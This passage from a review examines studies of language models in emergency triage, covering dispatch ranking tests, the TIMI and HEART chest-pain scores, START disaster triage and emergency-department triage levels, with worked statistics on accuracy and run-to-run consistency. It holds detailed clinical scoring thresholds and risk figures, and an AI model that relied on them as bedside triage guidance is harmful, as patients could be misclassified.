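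The test compared the model's choices with the vote of a panel of paramedics who judged the same requests, and did not include what later happened to the patients. A request might describe a woman's fall when the real problem was that her heart had briefly stopped. If the model and the panel both prioritized the same other patient over her, the test would count that as a success.

A model's agreement with a fallible panel puts only loose limits on its accuracy. Suppose a panel picks the sickest patient in 80 of 100 groups, and a model agrees with the panel in 76. If all 24 disagreements fall in groups where the panel was right, the model picks the sickest patient in only 80 − 24 = 56 groups. If the model is right in all 20 groups where the panel was wrong, it picks the sickest patient in 76 + 20 = 96. To find out whether the model was more or less accurate than the paramedics, researchers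 would have to link the requests to hospital and death records, as Marincowitz and colleagues did for the Yorkshire callers.

### Diagnoses from paramedic students' reports

A patient care report is the record an ambulance crew writes about a patient. For *Accuracy of Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Predict the Diagnosis* (2025), Miller, Franc and colleagues gave GPT-4 a convenience sample of 104 such reports written by paramedic students and asked for the single most likely diagnosis. An experienced paramedic read each report and listed three possible diagnoses. GPT-4's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the three, which it did in 78 cases, or 75%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 83%.

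Two emergency physicians then independently reviewed the 26 mismatches and judged the paramedic's diagnosis more likely to be correct in only six. The 75% figure may therefore understate the model's performance, since many of its "wrong" answers were reasonable readings of the report. But the test was also lenient, because the model had three chances to match. The paramedic and the physicians were also judging the most likely explanation of a written record, and no hospital diagnosis was used to check their answers. When the physicians preferred the paramedic's diagnosis, the model had usually named something more serious, an error that would tend to cause over-triage.

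In a 2026 conference abstract, Miller, Franc and Hertelendy give the same figures as in the earlier version but change "transport decisions" to "dispatch decisions" and say the model "triaged" the reports instead of "diagnosed". The new wording overstates the evidence, because a completed report can contain blood pressure, examination findings and the response to treatment, none of which a dispatcher normally has.

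### What one dangerous error in 104 means

In one of the 104 cases, Miller and colleagues judged that a transport decision based on the model's diagnosis could have endangered the patient through under-triage. They describe the rate as below 1%, which is correct for the sample (1/104 = 0.96%), but the true rate could be several times higher.

As with the prevention questions, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval comes from the binomial formula, here for no dangerous errors or one:

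(1 − p)¹⁰⁴ + 104 × p × (1 − p)¹⁰³ = 0.025

Solving for p gives an upper limit of 5.2%, and the lower limit is about 0.02%. For a service that carries 100,000 patients, a rate of 1% means 1,000 potentially dangerous decisions, a rate of 5% means 5,000, and the lower limit means about 24. The study is compatible with both 24 and 5,000, and a service manager would make very different decisions in those two cases.

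Even if ChatGPT had made no errors on the 104 reports, its true error rate could still have been almost 3%. When there are no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate p is roughly 3 ÷ n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when p is about 3 ÷ n. To show that dangerous errors occur less than once in 1,000 patients, researchers would need about 3,000 reports with no such errors, or about 4,700 with one.

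The rate also looks low because its denominator includes patients who were not seriously ill, most of whom can't be dangerously under-triaged. If 20 of the 104 patients had been seriously ill (an invented number), the model would have dangerously under-triaged 1 in 20 of them, with an interval from about 0.1% to 25%. All these intervals also assume a random sample, but the study used a convenience sample of students' reports. The physicians reviewed only the cases where the model and the paramedic disagreed, so they could not catch a mistake that both had made.

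A triage system can be more accurate overall and still under-triage more patients. In Singapore, Lee and colleagues compared call-centre specialists with a conventional machine-learning model, not an LLM, that sorted calls into three levels of urgency. The model was right for 60.8% of calls and the specialists for 47.6%. It over-triaged 31.1% of calls, compared with 45.7% for the specialists, but under-triaged 8.1%, compared with their 6.7%. In 100,000 calls, that would mean 14,600 fewer over-triaged patients and 1,400 more under-triaged ones. In a sample of 104, the difference in under-triage would be one or two people, too few to notice.

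### Radio reports about injured children

Before an injured child reaches the hospital, staff must decide how much of the trauma team to assemble, often with only a brief radio or telephone report from the ambulance. In a study published in June 2026, Balaji, Fox and Seger, with colleagues mainly at the University at Buffalo, had an LLM interpret the reports from 133 such cases in the past.

In *Trauma triage is challenging*, the university's account of the work, Goldbaum (2026) reports that more than 98% of the words in the call transcripts were nonmedical. The model shortened the transcripts by about 80% while preserving accuracy, and chose the level of response about as accurately as trauma staff. When staff who had made a wrong decision saw the model's output, their odds of correcting it tripled. If one in five would have corrected the decision anyway, tripling the odds from 1:4 to 3:4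 means that about 43% would now do so, compared with 60% if the chance itself had tripled.

This result is more useful than another agreement rate because it measures whether the model's output changed a professional's decision. But it covers only decisions that were initially wrong. Staff can also abandon a correct decision after reading a bad recommendation, and whether the tool helps overall depends on how often each kind of change happens. No child's treatment depended on the answers, and Balaji and colleagues want further studies of clinical outcomes before widespread use.

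A summary can make a rambling report easier to use, but it can't add information the paramedics left out. Peter Kim, a surgeon on the team, told Goldbaum that paramedics sometimes forget to mention a dangerous vital sign or say only that the vitals "look okay". A model can point out what is missing, but someone then has to ask the crew for it while they are still on the line.

### A dispatcher and a caller, both played by GPT-4o

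In *DispatchMAS* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues describe a system that simulates whole emergency calls, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both the dispatcher and the caller. The researchers built the scenarios from the records of 50 adults admitted to hospital as emergencies. They gave each patient two possible callers, such as a relative and a bystander, which made 100 calls.

At every turn, the dispatcher program updates its summary of the call and assigns the problem to one of 32 complaint types. It then retrieves the instructions for that type and asks one question or gives one instruction. If it doesn't have enough information to choose a type, it must use a "Lack of Information" category rather than guess. It may not offer a diagnosis, and it must ask about immediate dangers before secondary details. The caller program has only the information in its scenario and must speak like a layperson.

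Four physicians rated the transcripts. The dispatcher advised the caller in 91% of calls, contacted the right additional services, such as police or poison control, in 94%, and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. The physicians differed significantly in how they scored the contacts with other services. None of the 13 questions on the rating form were about whether the dispatcher had given the call the right priority, so the evaluation has no under-triage rate, the figure an ambulance service would probably want first. Lee and colleagues describe the 91% as "appropriate advice", but the question covered only whether the dispatcher gave any advice. The physicians rated its helpfulness separately, mostly at 4 or 5 out of 5.

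The simulated callers were also easy to deal with. All of them were at "123 Main Street", although Li and colleagues cite trouble locating callers as a major cause of delayed ambulances. In an extra test, callers with limited English used short, ungrammatical English sentences, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for fluent callers. A caller who speaks no English would be a much harder problem. Using GPT-4o on both sides may also have helped, since it is likely to interpret its own descriptions of symptoms correctly. The reported response times, such as 1.8 seconds in life-critical calls, were estimated from the number of utterances rather than measured.

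The simulation is better suited to comparing ways of wording a protocol. When the researchers varied how the dispatcher asked its questions, asking them one at a time scored better than asking several at once. A dispatch service could use such results to choose which wordings to try with human callers. Li and colleagues present the system as a platform for this kind of research and say that live use would require trials on real calls.

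### How the dispatch studies rate

Dispatch centres have begun adopting AI anyway. Carey's *Survey* (2026) covers a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating it. Respondents thought it should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, and EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts want it suspended until the city completes a public evaluation. Both reports discuss AI in general, so the systems may not be language models.

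Lee and colleagues searched six databases for studies of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Of the 692 records they found, 18 studies qualified. Only two of these, the ranking test by Shekhar and colleagues and DispatchMAS, used LLMs. The reviewers left out conference papers and preprints and did not check reference lists, so they may have missed some recent work. The 18 do not include the tests by Bushuven, Miller and Balaji, which is consistent with the review's focus on call-taking and dispatch. Those tests examined advice to bystanders and reports from crews who had already reached the patient.

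Eleven of the 18 studies built a prediction model from past data and tested it only on data from the same source, so a model may have learned patterns specific to one call centre. None of the 11 checked calibration, for example whether about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk actually deteriorate. The reviewers rated all 11 at high risk of bias, along with two retrospective evaluations of cardiac-arrest software already in use. Of the two randomised trials, both of older machine-learning tools, one had a high risk of bias and the other raised "some concerns".

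A single reviewer made these ratings, and the team added them only after the journal's peer reviewers had commented. Another group might grade some studies differently, but it would still struggle to judge the language models favourably. Neither the ranking test nor DispatchMAS involved a live caller. Lee and colleagues had high concerns about both the ranking test's methods and its applicability to real dispatch, and they left DispatchMAS unrated because none of their assessment tools suited a simulation.

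## Repeating the same chest-pain and disaster cases

A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so researchers have to repeat a case to learn how much the answer varies. Two groups did this on a large scale with versions of GPT-4 from September 2023, one on chest-pain scores and the other on disaster triage.

### The TIMI and HEART scores

The TIMI score is named after the Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction trials. The American College of Cardiology's *The TIMI Risk Score for Unstable Angina/Non-ST-elevation MI* (2010) reports that the score's developers analysed data from 3,910 patients in two drug trials and found seven features that independently predicted trouble within two weeks. Each feature is worth one point. The table shows the score for an invented 61-year-old woman.

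| TIMI item | Invented patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 61 | 0 |
| Three or more risk factors for coronary disease | High blood pressure only | 0 |
| A coronary artery known to be at least half blocked | None known | 0 |
| Aspirin in the past seven days | No | 0 |
| Two or more episodes of severe angina in 24 hours | Two | 1 |
| ST segment of the ECG shifted by at least 0.5 mm | Lowered by 1 mm | 1 |
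| Raised blood marker of heart damage | Troponin at twice the normal limit | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

MSD Manuals' *Risk of Adverse Events at 14 Days in Unstable Angina or NSTEMI* gives the share of patients at each total who died, had a heart attack or needed an urgent procedure to restore blood flow. The share was 4.7% for a total of 0 or 1, 8.3% for 2, 13.2% for 3, 19.9% for 4, 26.2% for 5, and 40.9% for 6 or 7. The woman's risk is therefore about 13%.

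All the patients in those trials already had a diagnosis of unstable angina or a heart attack. Dutch doctors designed the HEART score for people who come to an emergency department with chest pain, most of whom have neither condition. The score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items.

| HEART item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious | 1 |
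| ECG | Normal | Nonspecific changes | Significant ST depression | 2 |
| Age | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over | 1 |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more, or known artery disease | 1 |
| Troponin | Normal | Up to three times the limit | Three times the limit or more | 1 |

Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) match each range of scores to an action in *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*. Patients with 0 to 3 points can go home. Hospitals generally admit those with 4 to 6 points for observation and treat those with 7 to 10 promptly, often with a catheter. In a Dutch validation study, 1.7% of the lowest group, 16.6% of the middle group and 50.1% of the top group had a heart attack, had a procedure to reopen an artery, or died within six weeks. The woman scores 6. If her doctor found her story highly suspicious instead of moderately suspicious, she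 would score 7 and move into the top group.

*Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2011) gives c-statistics of 0.65 for the TIMI score and 0.90 for the HEART score. The c-statistic is the chance that a patient who goes on to have an event scored higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The real gap between the scores may be smaller, because the two figures come from different kinds of patients and Backus and Six helped to develop HEART.

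### Five runs on the same invented patients

In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) used a program to generate three datasets of 10,000 simulated patients each. The first contained only the seven TIMI items, and the second only the five HEART items. The third contained 44 facts from the history and physical examination, with no test results. The researchers uploaded each dataset to ChatGPT-4 in five separate chats and asked for a risk score for every patient and the weight given to each item. In each chat, ChatGPT produced one set of weights and applied it to the whole file instead of assessing patients one at a time, so the study compares five formulas for each dataset.

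ChatGPT's scores correlated closely with the true scores, at 0.898 for TIMI and 0.928 for HEART, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet they differed from the true score in 45% of cases for TIMI and 48% for HEART. These percentages compare ChatGPT's scores with the correct totals, although the paper's abstract can be read as saying that the scores changed between runs that often.

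The published weights are enough to calculate how TIMI scores change between runs. TIMI has seven yes-or-no items, so there are 128 possible patients. Applying the five sets of weights to all 128 and rounding to whole points reproduces the 45%. Across the five runs, 65% of these patients would get at least two different scores. About 39% would change risk group, using the usual division into low (0 to 2), intermediate (3 or 4) and high (5 to 7).

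The 61-year-old woman is one of those patients. Only three items count for her, and this is how the five runs weighted them:

| | Angina | ST shift | Blood marker | Total | Rounded | Risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True TIMI score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Intermediate |
| Run 1 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 3.50 | 4 | Intermediate |
| Run 2 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 2.45 | 2 | Low |
| Run 3 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.45 | 2 | Low |
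| Run 4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 4.20 | 4 | Intermediate |
| Run 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 2 | Low |

The five totals average 2.94, which is almost exactly right, but none of them rounds to 3. A doctor who asked the model only once would see a score that implies a risk of either 8% or 20%.

Correlation hides this because it covers the whole scale. Every run could tell a patient with one risk feature from a patient with six, and those easy distinctions push the correlation up. The typical size of the remaining error follows from the spread of ChatGPT's scores (a standard deviation of about 1.5 points) and the correlation r:

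typical error = 1.5 × √(1 − r²) = 1.5 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.65 points

That is small on a scale of seven, but a single point in the middle of the scale can change what a doctor does. Heston and Lewis also found the widest spread there. The runs had to agree at the extremes, since a patient with none of the features scores zero under any weights.

The HEART scores varied less between runs. With the published weights, the same woman scores between 6.0 and 6.1 points every time. But of the 2,405 patients whom ChatGPT rated low risk, 581 (24%) had a true HEART score in a higher risk group, and a doctor who relied on ChatGPT might have sent them home.

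Some of the disagreement with TIMI is a matter of medical opinion. TIMI counts an old narrowing of the arteries and a raised troponin equally, and a cardiologist might reasonably weight them differently. In one run ChatGPT gave recent aspirin use a negative weight, presumably because aspirin protects the heart, whereas TIMI counts it as a sign of higher risk. The simulated patients had no outcomes, so nobody can say which formula would have predicted better. But five different formulas cannot all be the best one, and a user could not tell which one had produced the answer.

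### Forty-four facts and no test results

The third set resembles what a doctor knows before the ECG and blood tests. On this set, individual runs correlated with their average at only 0.605. Patients whose average score was 4 on a ten-point scale received scores from 2 to 9 in individual runs. At least three of the five runs agreed on the broad type of diagnosis, such as heart, lung or stomach, for 56% of patients, compared with 29% expected from random picks among five equally likely categories. All five runs agreed for only 5% of patients.

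The weights suggest that ChatGPT was filling in a table more than reasoning about medicine. At first it assigned default weights to many items for "convenience" or "brevity", until the researchers told it to consider each one. Even then, in three of the five runs it gave being married the same weight as a previous heart attack, and in a fourth it gave being married more. The program that created the patients also drew their findings at random, and the paper mentions no rule to stop it from giving a patient both an abnormally slow and an abnormally fast pulse. ChatGPT might be more consistent with a coherent account of one real person, so the result is better evidence of how it scores a table of findings than of how it would perform in a bedside conversation.

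### Disaster triage by colour

After a train crash or an explosion, rescuers may have to sort dozens of people with no equipment and less than a minute for each. Many use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a Californian fire department and hospital introduced in 1983. Rescuers first tell everyone who can walk to move aside, and label them green. They then check whether each remaining person is breathing. Someone who does not breathe after a rescuer opens the airway is black, meaning dead or not expected to survive. A person is red, for immediate treatment, if they start breathing only when the airway is opened, take more than 30 breaths a minute, have poor circulation, or cannot follow simple commands. Everyone else is yellow and can wait for a while.

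In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's use of a fixed triage flowchart on 391 simulated patients, more than a quarter of them aged 16 or under. Five disaster-medicine physicians independently wrote nine prompts. The researchers ran every prompt on every patient ten times, for 35,190 answers, and told the model to reply with only the triage colour. Two specialists set the correct colours, and a third settled disagreements.

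GPT-4 chose the correct triage colour in 63.9% of its answers, over-triaged in 32.9% and under-triaged in 3.1%. Since 201 of the 391 patients were green, a program that always answered "green" would have scored 51%. The low under-triage rate is also due in large part to the mix of patients. Only 35 were red, and GPT-4 gave them a less urgent colour in 19.1% of answers.

The ten runs gave more than one colour in slightly more than half of the 3,519 combinations of prompt and patient. In 99 combinations, the answers included both red, for immediate treatment, and black, for patients considered dead or beyond saving. Only 27 patients got the same colour in all 90 answers.

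### Dividing up the variation

Franc and colleagues used a "gage repeatability and reproducibility" study, a method factory engineers use to check measuring instruments. Several inspectors each measure the same set of metal parts several times with one calliper. Repeatability is poor if a single inspector gets different readings for the same part, and reproducibility is poor if the inspectors' readings differ from one another. The rest of the variation reflects real differences between the parts. In the triage study, the patients corresponded to the parts, the prompts to the inspectors and GPT-4 to the calliper.

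The researchers numbered the colours from 1 (red) to 4 (black). For each prompt and patient, they took the range of the ten answers, which is the highest number minus the lowest. If the answers were eight yellows and two reds, for example, the range would be 1. The average range over all combinations gave an estimate of the variation between runs, and a similar calculation across prompts gave the variation due to wording. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so the total divides as follows:

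total variance = patients (81%) + prompts (4%) + repeated runs (14%)

These shares, which don't total exactly 100% because of rounding, show that repeating a question contributed more variation than rewording it. Wording still had a large effect on accuracy, which ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best. A model can repeat the same mistake, and the prompt that produced the most consistent answers was right only 54.4% of the time.

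Franc and colleagues cite industrial limits under which an instrument is fit for general use if it causes less than 10% of the variation, fit for low-risk use at 10% to 30%, and inadequate above that. Engineers normally apply those limits to standard deviations. Runs and prompts together account for 18% of the variance, and the square root of 0.18 is 0.42, so the figure to compare with the limits is 42%, which is in the inadequate range. Applying the limits directly to the variance would put the 18% in the low-risk range.

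The percentages have the same weakness as a correlation, because they depend on how varied the patients are. If the researchers had added a hundred people with easily sorted injuries, the patients' share would have grown and GPT-4 would have looked more consistent, even if its answers to the difficult cases had stayed the same. The count of patients whose colour changed is easier to interpret.

### Repeatability in 2026

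Newer models still change their answers when given the same case again. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tested ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, on 45 symptom descriptions that people had posted to a website for medical questions. Each model chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care ten times per case. The researchers measured agreement between the runs with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two ratings, treating each run as a rater. With an ordinary prompt, kappa ranged from 0.689 to 0.963, with a median of 0.766.

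GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, never recommended self-care, although two doctors had judged it right for 13 of the 45 cases. It was consistent partly because it sent everyone to a professional. When Kopka and Feufel told it to compare each case with familiar ones and think through the consequences, its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.7%, but its answers became less consistent, with kappa falling from 0.963 to 0.777. Setting the temperature to zero made little difference in the two models they tried.

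Every model recognised both emergencies in every run with the ordinary prompt, but with a different prompt, GPT-4.1 missed an emergency in 4 of 20 answers. Two cases are too few to show how consistent the models are in emergencies generally.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) included many more emergencies. In August 2026 the researchers gave six models 50 invented cases in Chinese, half of which needed immediate hospital care, and repeated each case three times. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same triage level in all three runs for 78% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol for 94% and the Chinese health assistant Ant Afu for 96%. The researchers also looked at the worst of the three answers for each emergency. Claude failed to send the patient to hospital at least once in 3 of the 25 emergencies and Kimi 3.0 in 1, while the other four models never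 did. Claude missed an emergency in 5 of its 75 answers, so it must have sent at least one of those three patients to hospital in another run.

These models look much more consistent than GPT-4 did in the disaster test, and they probably are, but part of the difference comes from the number of runs. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one particular other answer 5% of the time, two runs will match in 90.5% of cases, three in about 86% and ten in only about 60%. Agreement over three runs on urology cases therefore cannot be compared directly with agreement over ten runs on disaster victims.

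Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked 150 questions about breathing problems twice, about ten days apart. The clinical content was consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. They used the public websites, so they could not tell whether the differences came from chance or an unannounced update, either of which could give a patient a different answer the following week.

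### Doctors disagree too

Defenders of the chatbots can point out that two doctors often score the same patient differently. Mosley, Davis and Truax (2025), in *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians*, asked a senior doctor and a trainee to score the same 75 emergency patients separately. For 14 patients (18.7%), one doctor's score fell in the range for discharge and the other's did not. The paper reports a kappa of 0.26 for this split, but its counts give about 0.58, so the lower figure probably describes agreement on the exact score. Such conflicts occurred for 8% of patients scored with a printed form and 24% of those scored without one, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

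ChatGPT's low-risk ratings conflicted with the true HEART score for only 8% of Heston and Lewis's patients. This doesn't show that it did better than the doctors, because they had to interpret a conversation and an ECG, while ChatGPT received both already classified. Where the researchers could compare individual items, the doctors differed most on those two. ChatGPT's scores varied when it combined the items, whereas a doctor adding up the same items would get the same total each time.

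Disaster triage offers a closer comparison. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of people using START, and most of those studies used simulated victims.

| Correct colour | GPT-4 right | People right |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 80.9% | 80% |
| Yellow | 50.8% | 66% |
| Green | 69.4% | 87% |
| Black | 64.6% | 85% |
| All patients | 63.9% | 73% |

People over-triaged 14% of victims and under-triaged 10%, so GPT-4 erred more often but more cautiously. The human studies excluded children and used other cases, and their accuracy ranged from 27% to 99%, so their average is only a rough benchmark. People can also do poorly on written cases. In *Validity and reliability of the South African Triage Scale in prehospital providers*, 102 ambulance workers used a different scale from START to triage 50 vignettes. They chose the right colour in 56.5% of their answers and under-triaged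 in 29.5%.

None of these human studies had the same person unknowingly rate the same case twice. Disagreement between two doctors resembles the difference between two prompts or two models. The human equivalent of a repeated run is one doctor rating the same case again, which would mean showing it to her weeks later with the name and other incidental details changed. A fair comparison would give doctors and the model the same cases and information, repeat each case equally often, and count dangerous changes in the ratings separately from harmless ones.

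It would also need a better standard than START. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* includes work by Kahn and colleagues, who compared START colours with the outcomes of victims of a real train crash and found poor agreement, with a great deal of over-triage. A model or a rescuer could therefore follow the flowchart perfectly and still give too many people high priority.

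Heston and Lewis suggest combining language models with established scores. A model might pick out the seven TIMI items from a patient's notes and leave the addition to an ordinary calculator, which would avoid inconsistent arithmetic. The total would then change only if the model picked out different items, and a doctor could check each item against the record.

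## Emergency department triage from records and from conversations

Emergency departments record a triage level and visit notes for every patient, so researchers can test a model on thousands of real cases that already have an answer. Some newer tests replace the notes with the conversation between nurse and patient.

### Choosing between two patients

Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, drew on 251,401 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They formed 10,000 pairs of patients with different Emergency Severity Index levels and asked GPT-4 which patient in each pair was more urgent. GPT-4 received the main complaint, the history of the illness and a list of symptoms from the first physician's note, but no vital signs. It chose the patient with the more urgent recorded level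 in 89% of pairs. On a subsample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 scored 88% and the paper's first author, a resident doctor, scored 86%.

Five levels can form ten different pairings, and the researchers used 1,000 pairs of each. Most of the pairs were therefore easy.

| Distance between the two levels | Pairs | GPT-4 correct, average |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 4,000 | 78.5% |
| Two levels | 3,000 | 94% |
| Three levels | 2,000 | 98.5% |
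| Four levels | 1,000 | 100% |

In a real department, most patients are close together on the scale. When Williams and colleagues weighted the pairings by how often they occur, accuracy fell to 83%. Accuracy was 75% for pairings of a level 2 patient with a level 3 patient, where a mistake can mean a missed heart attack.

Choosing within a pair is also easier than assigning a level. Random guessing gets half the pairs right but only a fifth of the levels when there are five. A consistent bias also doesn't have to affect the ranking within a pair. A model that rates patients at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets every level wrong but ranks every pair correctly. GPT-4 may have such a bias. In *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, it assigned a median ESI level of 2 to patients whom nurses and a doctor placed at a median of 3. Williams and colleagues also left out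 pairs with equal levels, so they didn't test whether GPT-4 could recognise that neither patient should go first.

Williams and colleagues argue that comparing two patients is closer to practice, since a doctor with one resuscitation bed left needs to know who should have it. They also suggest that a model might do better at assigning levels, because ESI is a set of instructions and models are good at following them, but later tests do not support that suggestion.

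A follow-up from the same university, *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of pairs matters. The researchers paired 228,104 children's visits at random, again leaving out pairs with equal levels. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 73% of pairs, and in 87% once they removed pairs one level apart. Half of all the pairs set level 3 against level 4, and the model got 65% of those right. GPT-4 got 85% right on the same pairing in adults, so the mix of pairs does not fully explain the lower score in children. Narang and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contains too little about children.

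Both studies took the patient's story from a note that a clinician wrote after triage. By then the patient may have got worse, or remembered something important, so the model could have had facts that the triage nurse lacked.

### Assigning a level to every patient

Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors*, compared ChatGPT with four resident doctors who worked in an emergency department but had no triage training. They turned 124 cases from a single day at a Düsseldorf hospital into vignettes. The doctors and ChatGPT sorted them using the Manchester Triage System, a five-colour scale common in Europe, without its flowcharts. The GPT-4 version of ChatGPT agreed with a consensus of trained raters about as closely as the doctors did, with an average weighted kappa of 0.67 against the doctors' 0.68. The trained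 raters reached 0.82 with each other.

ChatGPT and the doctors had similar scores but made opposite errors. ChatGPT put 12.5% of patients in the most urgent category, compared with 4% in the consensus. The doctors put 17.3% in the least urgent category, compared with 7.3% in the consensus. Picking the better of the two answers for each patient would have raised kappa to 0.84. But when the doctors could revise their answers after seeing ChatGPT's answers and explanations, kappa reached only 0.70, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The doctors presumably could not tell when ChatGPT was right.

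In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, giving seven models 39,375 cases from real visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Each patient had received an ESI level on arrival from one of 25 emergency physicians. The models received the patient's age and symptoms, plus any vital signs and level of consciousness that the physician had recorded.

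| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the best exact agreement as 61.7%, which does not match the results table. Both figures overstate DeepSeek's agreement, because the researchers dropped answers in an invalid format, such as those that named a clinic the hospital does not have. This removed 9.6% of DeepSeek's cases, more than for any other model. If every dropped answer counted as wrong, DeepSeek's agreement would be about 54%.

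Gemini and GPT-5 Instant assigned the same triage level as the physicians about equally often, but Gemini's kappa was far higher, so GPT-5 Instant's errors must have been much less related to the urgency the physicians saw. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. Yet when Nedos and colleagues asked which patients needed admission, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of those the physicians had admitted. A model can therefore overrate urgency on average and still recommend sending seriously ill people home.

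The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The physicians could see whether a patient was pale or struggling to breathe, even if they did not write it down. The models also had to assign an ESI level, choose a clinic and predict admission in response to a single prompt, which the researchers did not adapt to any model. Companies have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the ranking is of little use to a hospital choosing one now.

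### Whether the recorded level is a sound standard

Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in the records. By Sax and colleagues' standard, the Californian nurses chose the right level for only about 68% of patients, so a model that was always right would match their records only about 68% of the time. If the Greek records were about as reliable, that model's score would be only about nine points above DeepSeek's 59%.

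Errors in the records probably do not explain most of the disagreement, however. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, gave GPT-4o the same basic prompt on three sets of cases whose levels differ in reliability:

- On practice cases from the ESI handbook, which have agreed answers, its weighted kappa was 0.92.
- On Korean hospital records that three experts had relabelled in hindsight, it was 0.60.
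- On US hospital records with the nurse's original level, it was 0.56.

GPT-4o's scores on the relabelled Korean records and the US records differed by only 0.04. If wrong labels were the main problem, it should have done much better on the Korean records, though other differences between the sets could also have affected the result. The handbook cases are clear and complete, and because the handbook is public, they may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

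Researchers can also check a model against patients' outcomes. Narang and colleagues examined pairs of children in which the hospital admitted only one. The nurse had given that child the more urgent level in 91% of pairs, and GPT-5-mini chose that child in 85%. For death within 30 days and longer stays in intensive care, the model did at least as well as the recorded level, though only 217 pairs involved a death. Admission is the weakest test of the three, because it depends partly on a hospital's habits and perhaps on the triage level itself.

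Comparing a model's triage levels with the triage levels staff recorded can show that the model sorts patients badly, but it cannot show that the model is better than the staff. To test that, researchers would need patient outcomes, or experts who review the disputed cases without knowing which level came from the model.

### Recorded conversations in three Korean hospitals

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on unsummarised Korean transcripts of 1,057 triage conversations between nurses and patients, recorded at three South Korean hospitals in 2022. The models had to separate urgent patients, at level 3 of the five-level Korean scale, from those at levels 4 and 5. The models had no vital signs unless somebody mentioned them aloud.

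The researchers checked their reference standard better than most. Two emergency physicians independently rated 50 of the cases without seeing the nurse's level, and a third settled any differences. The physicians agreed with the nurse in 46 cases and thought the level too low in the other four.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 73.8% of cases and took about two seconds for each. It identified 68% of the urgent patients, and 94% of the patients it flagged as urgent were urgent. Lee, Jung and colleagues conclude that language models can triage accurately from conversation alone.

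The accuracy figure supports this less well than it seems, because 72.0% of the patients were urgent. A program that always answered "urgent" would have scored 72.0%, the same as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did draw useful information from the conversations. Its sensitivity and specificity averaged 78%, compared with 50% for a program that gives every patient the same answer.

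The study also left out patients at triage levels 1 and 2, for whom triage matters most. Staff asked for consent after triage and did not record these patients, to avoid delaying their treatment. The results therefore apply only to people whom a nurse had already judged not to be critically ill, and they cannot show whether a model would notice a heart attack in someone who mentions the symptoms in passing.

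In 62 cases, the three best models all gave the same triage level, which differed from the nurse's. The researchers reviewed these cases and attributed only four to nurse error. The models often over-triaged minor injuries when somebody mentioned pain or bleeding, and rated head injuries as urgent however mild they were. Of the 33 patients they wrongly placed too low, 12 had come from another clinic or hospital, a fact missing from the conversation. A nurse with the referral would know that another doctor was already worried.

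### Triage while the conversation unfolds

The Korean models read each conversation after it had ended, whereas a nurse starts to form a judgement after the first few sentences and revises it as the patient says more. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models also revise their judgements.

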